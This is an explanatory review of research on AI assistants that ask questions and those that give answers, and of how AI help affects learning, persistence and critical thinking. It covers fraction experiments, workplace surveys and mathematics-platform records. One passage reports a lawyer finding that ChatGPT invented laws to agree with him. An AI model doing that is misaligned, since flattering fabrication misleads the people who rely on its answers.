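# AI assistants that strengthen users' own reasoning instead of supplying conclusions

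## What it means for an assistant to strengthen reasoning

Most AI chatbots are answering assistants, which respond to a request with a finished answer or conclusion. A questioning assistant responds with questions, hints and checks, so that the person reaches the conclusion. Researchers have built such assistants for particular classrooms, and in 2025 the best-known chatbots each gained a similar mode: study mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT, learning mode in Anthropic's Claude and Guided Learning in Google's Gemini. The motivation is a worry that people who let a machine think for them will get worse at thinking or stop bothering to do it. It is still unclear whether questioning assistants protect people's ability to judge for themselves, and how many people will use one when they can easily get a direct answer.

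### One problem, three responses

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults online fraction problems similar to (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had a chatbot in a sidebar and could type "answer?" to get the solution. For this problem, a bare answer would be 5/16, without the steps for reaching it.

An explained answer also shows the working. One half is 4/8, so the bracket comes to 3/8. Multiplying 3/8 by 5/6 gives 15/48, and dividing top and bottom by 3 gives 5/16. The user can follow every line and may well learn something. But the assistant made all the decisions, such as starting with the bracket and turning the half into eighths.

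A questioning assistant might begin by asking which part to work out first. Suppose the user replies that the whole expression equals 5/6. This mistake is useful because it is the result of subtracting the numerators and denominators separately: 7 − 1 = 6 and 8 − 2 = 6, which gives 6/6, or 1, and 1 × 5/6 = 5/6. The assistant could then ask whether taking a half away from something smaller than 1 can leave 1. The user sees that it can't, goes back, perhaps needs a hint about eighths, and finishes. This takes minutes instead of the seconds the bare answer took, but the user has done the subtraction.

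The same choice arises with questions that have no answer key. Suppose an article reports that a town's schools banned phones and that exam results rose the following year, and concludes that the ban raised the results. A reader asks a chatbot whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. The chatbot could simply answer "no", or it could also explain that the article covers only one town and that results may have risen everywhere that year. Alternatively, it could ask the reader what the article claims, which evidence bears on that claim, what else might have changed that year, and what they would expect to see in a town without a ban. The reader may also conclude "no", or may raise a detail from the article that a simple "no" would have left out. A voter weighing a campaign claim could have the same exchange.

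Questions can still steer users toward a conclusion, though. This hardly matters in the fraction example, since everyone agrees on the answer. In the article example, an assistant that asks only about weaknesses in the evidence will lead most readers to "no" about as reliably as if it had told them.

### Offloading, scaffolding and Socratic questioning

Asking for just the answer is a case of cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines this as physical action that changes the information processing a task requires, to reduce mental demand. Its examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Using a shopping list or a calculator also counts. The definition doesn't imply that offloading is bad, and people lose little by not memorising their groceries. Offloading becomes a problem when a person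 hands over the part of a task they wanted to be able to do themselves, or when the aid won't always be available.

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, introduced the word "scaffolding" for the support a tutor gave a child building a wooden pyramid puzzle, which let the child do what would have been out of reach alone. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, complained that the word had since grown so broad that its meaning was unclear, and went back to what the tutor did. The tutor kept judging what the child could manage and fitted the help to that, with the aim that the child would end up managing alone.

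The term for withdrawing help, "fading", came later, and Pea credits it to Collins, Brown and Newman in 1989. He treats fading as part of scaffolding. Where support never fades, he says the right term is "distributed intelligence", something a person and a tool accomplish together. He doesn't mean that as an insult, since people do many things with computers that nobody could do without them, and in those cases fading is impossible. But his definition sets a demanding standard for an assistant that asks questions. A chatbot that still asks the same four questions about every essay after six months isn't scaffolding by that definition, though it may well lead to better essays.

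Socratic questioning means asking a person to state, justify and test their own view instead of telling them the right one. It is named after Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues questions people about views they hold with confidence. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Socratic chatbot built for secondary-school essay writers. Its version of the method comes from a framework by Paul and Elder, in which questions clarify ideas, probe assumptions and evidence, bring in other perspectives and follow out implications. The chatbot first analyses the essay for weak spots and uses the analysis to choose what to ask about, without showing it to the student. The developers instruct it not to supply answers, sample arguments or rewritten passages.

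Scaffolding and Socratic questioning overlap but differ. A hint about eighths, for example, is scaffolding but not very Socratic. A good Socratic question may leave a person less sure than before, which is sometimes right for a voter, though odd in tutoring.

### The assistance dilemma

A learner who gets too much help from an assistant never practises the skill, and one who gets too little can't start a problem like 7/8 − 1/2, so doesn't practise it either. Researchers on tutoring software call this the assistance dilemma. *Assistance dilemma*, a wiki entry from LearnLab, a research centre on learning, places it at the centre of a long debate in education between supporters of direct instruction and drill, which give more assistance, and supporters of discovery and learning by doing, which give less. The entry proposes working out how much help of which kind is best for a given goal and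 state of knowledge, rather than asking which side is right.

The fraction problem shows why no single level of help suits everyone. "Try writing both as eighths" is a good hint for someone who has forgotten about common denominators. Someone who was about to do that anyway doesn't need the hint, and it may do slight harm by taking away the chance to remember. The hint won't help someone who doesn't know what a denominator is, and who probably needs a worked example before any questions.

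In a 1975 study recounted by VanLehn and colleagues (2007), Wood and Middleton watched adults teach young children to assemble a puzzle. Children gained most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give just enough information to move forward. Three tutors gave far more help, relying almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and asking the child to repeat it, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". Three tutors and one puzzle are too little evidence for a general rule about adults using chatbots, but the result is what the dilemma would lead us to expect.

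One tempting way out is to let learners choose how much help they get. Pea saw a flaw in this when he reviewed science software that offered every student the same prompts. Students who don't know how to structure a problem are badly placed to pick the support they need, and he remarked that "they need scaffolds for the scaffolds". A chatbot has an advantage over that software in principle, because it can respond to what the person typed: the wrong answer 5/6 points to a particular misunderstanding. Whether today's chatbots diagnose such things reliably is a matter for trials. (Whether an assistant has any business withholding an answer that an adult has asked for is a separate argument.)

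### Doing well with help and having learned

An experiment that gave people different amounts of help and counted the problems they got right would not settle the dilemma, because it would measure performance rather than learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that carries over to new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and it fluctuates. The paper reports that some of the conditions that produce the most errors in practice also produce the most learning.

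*Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) describes an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor in which people learned formulas for the volumes of several solids. Some practised one kind of solid at a time, and others practised the kinds mixed together. A week later, the people who had mixed them solved 63 percent of new problems, against 20 percent for the others. In an older experiment on hand movements, practising one pattern at a time looked better during practice, so researchers who stopped there would have recommended the wrong method. Learners can make the same mistake. In a study of keystroke patterns, people who had practised one pattern at a time were markedly overconfident about the next day's test, while those who had mixed the patterns predicted their scores quite closely.

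Bjork and Bjork explain this with two kinds of memory strength. Storage strength is how well a piece of knowledge connects with the person's other knowledge. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind at a given moment, which depends heavily on recent exposure and on cues in the surroundings. Performance at any moment depends only on retrieval strength. People learn little from further practice when the knowledge is already at its most accessible, and more when they have to work to recall it.

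In "Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way" (2011), Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the phrase "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow practice but improve what learners retain. The most relevant here is the generation effect, the lasting benefit of producing an answer instead of being shown it. They write that learners who look up what they could have worked out "rob" themselves of "a powerful learning opportunity". This argument, made more than a decade before ChatGPT's study mode existed, is most of the theoretical case for an assistant that asks questions.

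The case depends on whether the user could have worked out the answer. Bjork (2016), in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, adds that a difficulty becomes undesirable when the learner lacks the prior knowledge or cues needed to succeed. But Bjork and Bjork also report that a test can make later study more effective even when learners are certain to get it wrong. So a failed attempt can help if the learner then has a chance to study the right answer. If that carries over to chatbots, it favours an assistant that asks the user to try first and then gives the answer over one that never gives it.

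The results of these experiments might not carry over to AI assistants, because none of the experiments involved chatbots and many concern the order and timing of practice rather than how a helper should reply. Questioning can also make learners seem more capable than they are, since a learner can reach the answer 5/16 by following a series of leading hints. Pea had a similar worry that students who filled in templates in science software might be parroting, and compared them with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following subtle cues from his owner.

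### What a study can measure

A useful test is therefore given after the help ends. The simplest measure is unaided performance, or how well people do a task without the AI. Liu and colleagues removed the chatbot without warning, gave everyone the same three additional fraction problems, and counted how many each person solved.

Liu and colleagues also measured persistence, the willingness to keep working on something hard, by counting how often participants pressed a "skip" button. They told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty, so nobody needed to skip for fear of a mistake. In a version with reading passages, they also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since that was too little time to read the text. They call skipping a clear measure of motivation, independent of ability. That seems a little strong, because a person with no idea how to start has less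 reason to try, and the pay didn't depend on correct answers. A skipped problem also counts as unsolved, so skipping partly overlaps with the measure of problems solved, although some people attempt every problem and get it wrong.

Independent judgment is the ability to reach, defend and revise a conclusion for oneself, including noticing when advice is wrong. It is by far the hardest of these to measure. Two readers may both say that the article about phones fails to prove its point, one because she wondered about other towns and the other because he distrusts newspapers, and their answers would earn the same mark. Favero and colleagues similarly argue that a tutoring design may change how students reason and revise when writing essays even if the final scores barely differ, so researchers have to look at the process as well. They have to give people bad advice to see whether they notice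 it, and new evidence to see whether they revise their conclusions sensibly.

A fractions test shows whether a person can do the task alone, an ability that helps a good deal in spotting someone else's wrong answer. It can't show whether the person would check an AI's answer, or would hold out against a wrong one stated confidently, so a test score is only a partial stand-in for independent judgment.

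That gap matters more for AI than for a single tutor. A tutor who gives away answers affects one classroom, and the next tutor has different faults. A few AI systems answer a very large number of people, and when a company changes how its chatbot replies, the change reaches all of its users. The effect may extend beyond skills to opinions. Favero and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people wrote with the help of an opinionated language model, and both the views in their texts and the opinions they reported afterwards shifted. If those few systems usually supply conclusions, a great many people will get beliefs from the same sources. If the systems usually ask questions instead, that approach will reach just as many people, and so will any slant in the questions.

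### How to read the effect sizes

Studies use different tests, so researchers often compare results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of the typical spread of scores. They divide the difference between two groups' averages by that spread. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, people who had earlier had access to the chatbot solved 57 percent of the final problems, and the comparison group solved 74 percent. Dividing the 17-point gap by a spread of about 38 points gives an effect of roughly −0.45 SD. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person from the chatbot group would outscore about a third of the comparison group, instead of half. This estimate is rough because there were only three final problems.

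The 95 percent confidence interval for this effect ran from −0.69 to −0.22, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest effect to a large one. Liu and colleagues also point out a flaw in the experiment. They excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, but a chatbot could help weak solvers meet that requirement, so weak solvers were excluded mainly from the group without one. When they repeated the experiment with a fairer rule, the effect was −0.20.

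Effect sizes in standard deviations (SD) also depend on who takes the test. A 5-point gain is 0.25 SD in a mixed group whose scores have an SD of 20 points, but 0.5 SD in a more uniform group with an SD of 10.

The average gain also depends on which students it covers. Suppose a school holds a lottery among 200 students and offers a questioning assistant to the 100 winners. Forty of them use it and gain 5 points each, while the other sixty never open it and gain nothing. The average gain across all 100 winners is 2 points, or 0.10 standard deviations (SD) if the SD is 20 points. This is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of the offer on everyone who received it. Among the forty users, the gain is 0.25 SD.

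Researchers usually put the smaller figure first because a lottery decided who got the offer, but the students chose whether to use it. Students who open a study tool without prompting may already be keener, and might have improved without it. Something similar happened in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, where 12 percent of the people with a chatbot reported that they never used it. Those people solved 89 percent of the final problems, against 77 percent in the group that had no chatbot. The difference is probably because people who were already comfortable with fractions left the chatbot alone, though a short and easy pretest had found no significant difference between the groups.

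Both figures are worth having, since a school deciding whether to buy the tool needs the intention-to-treat effect, while a student deciding whether to open it cares about the effect on those who use it. The two can differ widely, because an assistant that helps its users a lot will still have an intention-to-treat effect near zero if hardly anyone opens it.

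## What surveys and usage records show about AI help and critical thinking

Much of the worry that people think less when they use AI comes from surveys, in which people describe their own habits, and from records of students' online work. Most of these studies find that people who rely more on AI tend to think less or get worse results, but it is harder to tell whether AI is the cause.

### Confidence and checking at work

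In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers asked each person for three real examples of work done with it and kept 936 after removing vague and duplicate ones. In one example, a nurse had drafted a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetics, and in another, a teacher had generated a picture about hand washing.

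Lee and colleagues first showed people what might count as critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code, then asked them to answer yes or no to whether they had done any in each example. People said yes for 555 of the examples, about 59 percent. Among these, the nurse checked her pamphlet against her hospital's diabetes guidelines, and the teacher noticed that her picture had no soap dispensers and changed the prompt. Both were sensible, but they took very different amounts of thought, and each counts as one yes in the statistics.

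People also rated, on five-point scales, how confident they were that the AI could do the task and that they could do it themselves. Each extra point of confidence in the AI went with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For example, halving the odds lowers a 60 percent chance to about 43 percent. Each extra point of confidence in themselves went with odds about 30 percent higher, and confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output also went with higher odds. The statistical evidence is much firmer for confidence in the AI than for the other two kinds of confidence.

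One explanation is that people trust AI with easy tasks, which don't need much thought. A participant who wanted a passage to sound professional knew that ChatGPT could manage it and "just never thought about it". Lee and colleagues did not measure how hard each task was, so they can't rule this out. But difficulty doesn't explain why people who were more confident in themselves reported more thinking, since people should also feel more confident on easy tasks. Perhaps expertise matters, because people need some knowledge of a subject to see what is wrong with an answer. In their written comments, 58 people described trouble inspecting the AI's responses, sometimes because they didn't know enough about the topic.

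### Where the effort goes

Lee and colleagues also asked how AI had changed the effort of six mental activities, from recalling facts to evaluating results, compared with working without it. In most examples, people reported less effort for every one of the six. From the written comments, the team concluded that people shift their remaining effort from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's solutions into their own work. More broadly, they shift from doing a task to "stewardship", the team's term for steering the AI while staying responsible for the result.

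One participant, a lawyer, used ChatGPT to find laws relevant to a case but had to verify them by hand because it tended to make things up to agree with him. Another participant found that altering generated code to match existing code took more effort than writing the code from scratch.

Even for evaluation, people reported less effort in 55 percent of examples and more effort in only about 16 percent, so the ratings don't support the idea that a fixed amount of effort moves from producing to checking.

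Lower effort ratings don't necessarily mean that people thought less, and Lee and colleagues list several possible explanations. People may think just as much but feel supported, hand the thinking to the AI, or think less overall. They may also confuse an easier task with easier critical thinking. The team noticed participants sometimes doing this when they were happy with the AI's answer.

The survey did not test how well participants could think, so its data don't support Fortune's (2025) report that it linked leaning too much on tools such as ChatGPT with weaker critical thinking. The paper's alarming phrase "atrophied and unprepared" comes from its introduction, where Lee and colleagues summarise Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation. She argued that when machines take over routine work, people lose the practice they need for the unusual cases that machines leave to them.

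Bainbridge's argument may well apply to chatbots. In a later post, Microsoft Research noted that people seem to review AI output less critically when the stakes are low and more thoroughly when they are high. If she is right, though, people who check only the important cases will be out of practice when one arrives. A survey that each person answered only once can't show whether this has happened to anyone.

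### Surveys of habits and scores

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, looked for a link between AI use and critical-thinking skills. The study drew on surveys and interviews with 666 people of different ages and educational backgrounds (abstract in SBS Swiss Business School, *2024 Study on AI Tools in Society*, 2025). Dolan (2025), in *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading*, reported that frequent users showed weaker critical thinking, largely because of cognitive offloading (leaving thinking to the tools), and that the pattern was stronger among younger people.

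Gerlich's causal explanation is doubtful. The study treated offloading as a mediating factor, a step between using AI and thinking less well, but its data are correlations and would look much the same if the order were different. If people who find analysis hard hand more of it over, and so use AI more often, frequent users would offload more and score lower even if AI had not lowered anybody's score.

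The age pattern has a similar problem. Younger and older people also differ in schooling and years of practice, and the youngest adults of 2024 were teenagers when the pandemic closed their schools. A comparison of age groups at one moment can't separate those differences from the effect of AI. *Correction* (Gerlich, 2025) fixed an error in a table in September 2025, but it doesn't establish the order of cause and effect.

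Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that surveys linking frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking often depend on how people perceive their own behaviour. They interviewed 22 people about their AI habits and also gave them seven short reasoning problems. People who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience tended to solve fewer problems, with a correlation of −0.36. Because the sample was so small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.68 to +0.07, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. Bari and colleagues call the work exploratory.

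In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed a larger sample of 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. The survey included no reasoning problems. Students rated their agreement with statements about three habits: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to know why something works, and critical thinking, which here meant being open to other views and sceptical about evidence. They also rated how much they trusted generative AI and how routinely they used it for coursework.

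Students who trusted AI more used it more, and those who used it more reported less reflection, critical thinking and need to understand. In the team's statistical model, a student one standard deviation (SD) above average in routine use scored about 0.66 SD lower on reflection, 0.41 SD lower on critical thinking and 0.21 SD lower on the need to understand. Trust was linked to these habits almost entirely through use. The indirect link between trust and reflection is given as −0.39, which falls outside its printed confidence interval of −0.54 to −0.45, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

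Choudhuri and colleagues found much the same pattern among students at different stages of their degrees and with different amounts of AI experience. Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more and reported less of the three habits. This is compatible with what Lee and colleagues found about self-confidence, because their finding concerned people's confidence that they could do the job without AI, rather than their confidence in using it.

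### How far to trust self-reports

People don't judge their own thinking very accurately. A student who has just started to reflect seriously may notice more lapses and rate herself lower than a student who never reflects. Since the same questionnaire covered both AI use and thinking habits, students who like to see themselves as careful may also have reported more reflection and less AI use. Choudhuri and colleagues ran a statistical check for bias from using a single questionnaire and found no cause for concern, but such checks are fairly crude.

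Some people also conceal their AI use. Rismanchian, whose ALEKS study is described below, and other colleagues had earlier examined the coursework behaviour of 70 undergraduates. More than half of those who showed clear patterns of AI use denied it.

Reflection also plays opposite roles in the surveys of workers and STEM students. Lee and colleagues treated a person's general tendency to reflect as a trait that shapes how they use AI, and found that more reflective workers were more likely to report thinking critically while using it. Choudhuri and colleagues treated reflection as something that AI use might reduce. Both explanations are plausible, and they could both be true, since people who reflect less may use AI more and then reflect even less. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a similar possibility, which they call a "cognitive debt cycle". Both teams acknowledge that their results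 are associations. To see whether the cycle exists, researchers would need to follow the same students over time.

### Ten years of mathematics records

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses records from ALEKS instead of a student survey. ALEKS is an online mathematics platform that picks problems to suit what each student seems to know. The records cover 3.2 million learning interactions between 2015 and 2025, by students from Grade 5 (about age ten) to college. The University of California, Irvine carried out the work with McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

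The team compared word problems with graphing problems. A word problem about mixing two solutions, for example, is all text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graphing problem has no text to paste, and the student has to read a plot and move things around on the screen. Students who had become lazier or better at mathematics since 2022 should have sped up on both kinds of problem, while students using chatbots should have sped up mainly on word problems.

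Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graphing problems. It fell by 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. The age pattern makes sense if older students do more of their work unsupervised.

A student who gets a clear explanation from a chatbot also finishes sooner, so spending less time doesn't necessarily mean learning less. Rismanchian and colleagues therefore turned to ALEKS PPL, a placement test that more than 400 American colleges and universities use to decide which mathematics course a student starts in. Some students take it under supervision, and others take it remotely and unsupervised.

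Response times for word problems fell by about 12 percent relative to graphing problems on the unsupervised tests but didn't change on the supervised ones, so students hadn't become faster at word problems in general.

The team then looked at whether students answered correctly. ALEKS normally chooses questions according to how a student is doing, which would distort any comparison of scores, so they used only the extra questions that it assigns regardless of performance, one in every 30. Relative to graphing problems, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent on supervised tests and rose by 85 percent on unsupervised ones.

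This is better evidence than a survey can give because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty or self-knowledge, and the graphing problems provide a comparison within the same period and curriculum. Reverse causation is also much less of a worry, because students who struggle with mathematics may use chatbots more, but their struggles didn't determine when ChatGPT was released.

### What a 25 percent fall in odds means

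Entrepreneur's *Is ChatGPT Dulling Your Brain?* wrongly reported that students were 25 percent less likely to answer word problems correctly on supervised tests. The 25 percent refers to a fall in the odds of a correct answer. Suppose 80 percent of students used to answer a question correctly, which makes the odds 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. A 25 percent fall lowers the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent correct, a drop of 5 percentage points. If students had become 25 percent less likely to answer correctly, the share of correct answers would have fallen to 60 percent.

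Rismanchian and colleagues come close to this mistake in their introduction, where they write that "retention declines by approximately 25%". A fall from 80 to 75 percent would still matter across a whole country's students.

The size of the fall is uncertain, though. The learning-time result is based on millions of records, but the result for supervised answers uses 6,698 answers to 66 questions. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 2 percent to a 44 percent fall in the odds of a correct answer. In the example above, that means anything from almost no change to a drop from 80 percent correct to 69 percent.

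The team also randomly shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graphing problem" 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce an effect this large. It did in 5.6 percent of shuffles, and in 2.7 percent when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty. This is decent evidence of a fall, but it wouldn't be very surprising if a repeat of the study found a much smaller one.

### The pandemic and other explanations

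The records of supervised answers begin only in the third quarter of 2020, so all the pre-ChatGPT data come from the pandemic or soon after it. Rismanchian and colleagues found that dropping the quarters up to mid-2021 barely changed their estimate. But that leaves little more than a year of pre-ChatGPT results, from students whose schooling the pandemic had already disrupted. The learning-time records go back to 2015, so they include years before the pandemic.

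The pandemic could explain the fall only if it harmed later students' performance on word problems more than their graphing. This is plausible, because word problems also require reading. If students who arrived at college in 2025 read less well than those who arrived in 2021, they would do worse on word problems even if none had used a chatbot.

Rismanchian and colleagues reply that only a cause whose effect depends on supervision could make scores fall on supervised tests and rise on unsupervised ones. This assumes that both changes have the same cause. Weaker reading could lower the supervised scores while students who use AI during the test raise the unsupervised ones. The rise is therefore strong evidence that students use AI on unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence about why they do worse on supervised ones.

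AI use during study still seems the more likely explanation. Students' time on word problems fell over the same years, and Liu and colleagues found in an experiment that people solved fewer problems after losing access to a chatbot. But the learning-time records and the placement tests cover different students, and neither includes information on AI use, so nobody can check whether the students who used AI on their homework did worse on the tests.

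Four of the paper's five authors work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth has been an intern there. These ties are a reason for outsiders to repeat the analysis, and the team offers anonymised data on request. They don't justify dismissing the result, especially as the company is unlikely to welcome the finding that students are feeding its problems to chatbots.

### What kind of help people were getting

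None of these studies compared an assistant that gives answers with one that asks questions. Nearly all of the workers whom Lee and colleagues surveyed used ChatGPT, but the researchers didn't separate people who asked it for finished work from people who asked it to test their ideas. The average from the ALEKS records combines students who pasted in every problem, students who asked for a hint and students who never opened a chatbot. Some may have learned more with a chatbot's help, while others learned much less.

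Entrepreneur describes a study of more than 200 undergraduates at Middlebury College. Students who used AI like a tutor had higher test scores and wrote better essays than those who had it draft whole essays. If the students chose how to use AI, however, the more motivated ones may have chosen tutoring, and their motivation could explain the better results.

Some of the survey teams recommend designs for AI assistants. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest an AI "provocateur" that questions students' assumptions, or one that makes them choose between several solutions and justify the choice. Lee and colleagues suggest tools that interrupt people when they are likely to overlook a need for critical thinking. These ideas are reasonable, but estimating their effects requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to different assistants, because a correlation between trusting AI and reflecting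 less can't provide that estimate.

The workers' comments suggest when an assistant that asks questions might not work well. Forty-four people said they lacked time for critical thinking. One of them, a sales representative, had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, and used AI to save time. That person has good reason to avoid an assistant that replies with questions. Others couldn't judge the AI's work because they didn't know the subject, and gave translation as an example. Asking them whether a translation is accurate won't help if they can't read the language.

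## Experiments that take the AI away afterwards

Several research teams have randomly decided who gets an AI and later tested everyone without it, which avoids the main weakness of the surveys. Their results conflict. Adults who had a chatbot while solving fraction problems did worse afterwards than adults who had worked alone, but undergraduates who had ChatGPT while studying a new topic did better on later tests.

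Nearly all of these experiments used assistants that gave answers, so they can't show directly how an assistant that asks questions would affect users. But some participants asked for hints or explanations instead of answers, and their scores give a first clue.

### Fractions with GPT-5 in a sidebar

Liu and colleagues ran three trials with 1,222 American adults in total. In Experiment 1, 354 people worked through twelve fraction problems, from one-step problems such as 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step calculations. The researchers randomly chose 191 of them to have a sidebar with OpenAI's GPT-5. They had given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so it could answer correctly at once. The other 163 people worked alone. In both groups, anyone who answered wrongly then saw the correct solution.

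During practice, the chatbot group solved more problems and skipped fewer. Once the sidebar disappeared, the chatbot group solved fewer of the three test problems (57 percent against 74) and skipped more (20 percent against 11). The whole session took about 13 minutes.

One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice. People who worked it out the first time, or got it wrong and read the solution, had a better chance of remembering it than people who had copied 11/20 from a chatbot. This disadvantage of copying is real, but it partly reflects poorer memory of one calculation rather than weaker skill with fractions.

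### A flaw in the first experiment and its repair

The 17-point gap in Experiment 1 is probably too large, because weak solvers in the chatbot group avoided exclusion by copying answers. Participants had to answer three practice problems correctly and pass an attention check to be included. These rules excluded 43 of the 163 people without a chatbot (26 percent) but only 6 of the 191 people with one (3 percent).

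If the two groups were alike to begin with, the chatbot group kept about 44 people who would have been excluded had they worked alone. If those 44 solved one in ten of the test problems, the other 141 must have solved about 72 percent to bring the group's average to 57 percent, which would leave almost no gap between the groups. If the 44 solved three in ten, about half the gap remains. Nobody knows how many they solved, but the exclusions alone could have produced much of the difference.

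Liu and colleagues fixed this in Experiment 2, with 667 new people. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who got all three wrong or failed an attention check. This time, they lost similar shares of the two groups, 12 percent and 13 percent. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions its members had already seen, so that both groups had something taken away when the test began.

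The chatbot group solved 71 percent of the test problems, and the comparison group solved 77 percent. If the chatbot had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the gap was similar, at 78 percent against 85 percent.

The evidence on persistence is weaker. The chatbot group skipped 10 percent of the test problems and the comparison group skipped 7 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly less skipping in the chatbot group to 0.26 SD more. For fractions, the claim that AI makes people give up sooner depends mostly on Experiment 1, where the chatbot group had more weak solvers, which would have raised its skip rate too.

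Experiment 2 still had a smaller problem. Its instructions strongly encouraged people without a chatbot to use pen and paper and take their time, but the chatbot group didn't get this advice. People who already have their working on paper may well do better on the next three problems. Giving both groups the same advice would remove this doubt.

### Reading passages

In Experiment 3, 201 people read pairs of short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports. They answered multiple-choice questions about how one text's author would respond to the other text. People in the chatbot group could use GPT-5 for five questions and then answered three without it.

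After exclusions, 168 people remained. Those who had used the chatbot answered 76 percent of the final questions correctly and skipped 8 percent, while the comparison group answered 89 percent correctly and skipped 1 percent. The difference in correct answers was an effect of −0.42 SD. Both differences were statistically significant, and the exclusions were fairly even between the groups, so of the three trials, this one provides the best evidence of lost persistence.

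However, it has the same weakness in its instructions. Only the comparison group read the advice to take their time. Very quick answers counted as skips, so that advice may explain some of the difference in skipping.

Answering these questions is closer to independent judgment than solving fraction problems is, because people have to follow two arguments and see where they conflict. But each question has one right answer, and people never have to decide which author is right.

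Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of persistence. Someone who has seen a chatbot finish a task in seconds may find it more tiresome to do the same task alone. People who never struggle with a problem may also fail to learn what they are capable of. The trials didn't test either explanation. The comparison group had also practiced more, which would account for the AI group's lower scores. To find out whether using AI did harm beyond the lost practice, researchers would need a third group that spends the practice period on something unrelated, with no fractions and no AI.

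Everyone took the test immediately after losing access to the chatbot. The effect may disappear within an hour or build up over months of daily use, and we can't tell which from three sessions of about 15 minutes.

### Taking answers and asking for hints

At the end of Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked people in the chatbot group how they had used the chatbot. Most said they mainly used it to get answers, and these people did worst on the test.

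| How people used the chatbot | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers (189 people) | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarifications (82 people) | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all (37 people) | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group, no chatbot (277 people) | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who had no chatbot. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so hints may not be what protected them from the harm that answers do. Somebody who asks for a hint when the full answer is equally easy to get is probably willing to work, and might have done just as well with any assistant or none.

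Scores on the easy problems at the start give no clear sign that the hint group was better at fractions, which answers one version of this objection. The four groups' scores didn't differ significantly, and people who later asked for hints had solved about 71 percent, slightly fewer than those who later took answers. But the early problems reveal very little about motivation, because hint-takers, answer-takers and the comparison group all skipped only 1 or 2 percent of them. That left almost no room for a more motivated group to stand out.

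Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons are not necessarily causal. They think a Socratic AI is worth testing, but doubt that such tools will help more than marginally while complete answers remain so tempting. Even if the hints did cause the better scores, people who used them scored only about as well as those who had worked alone.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. The help may have made them slower, or slower solvers may have been more likely to ask for it.

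Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning people to an assistant that gives hints, as a trial in Turkish high schools did, or by nudging a random selection of people to ask for fewer answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach in an experiment on fractions with 704 people. Most had an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave a complete answer only on request. Between problems, a random selection of them saw a message about how much help they had requested so far and what this meant for their skills.

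The message roughly halved the odds that people asked for complete answers. It also raised the odds of success on the unaided test by about half, enough to raise a score of 60 percent to about 69 percent. A separate scheme awarded ten points for a correct answer reached alone or with general guidance, but only one point if the person had asked for the complete answer. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the points changed either outcome.

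Because people were randomly assigned to see the message, differences in motivation can't easily explain the result, so it is better evidence than the table above that requesting fewer answers helps. But the message also prompted people to reflect on how well they understood the problems, which could have improved their scores even if they had requested just as many answers.

### Programmers learning a new library

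Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who used the language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

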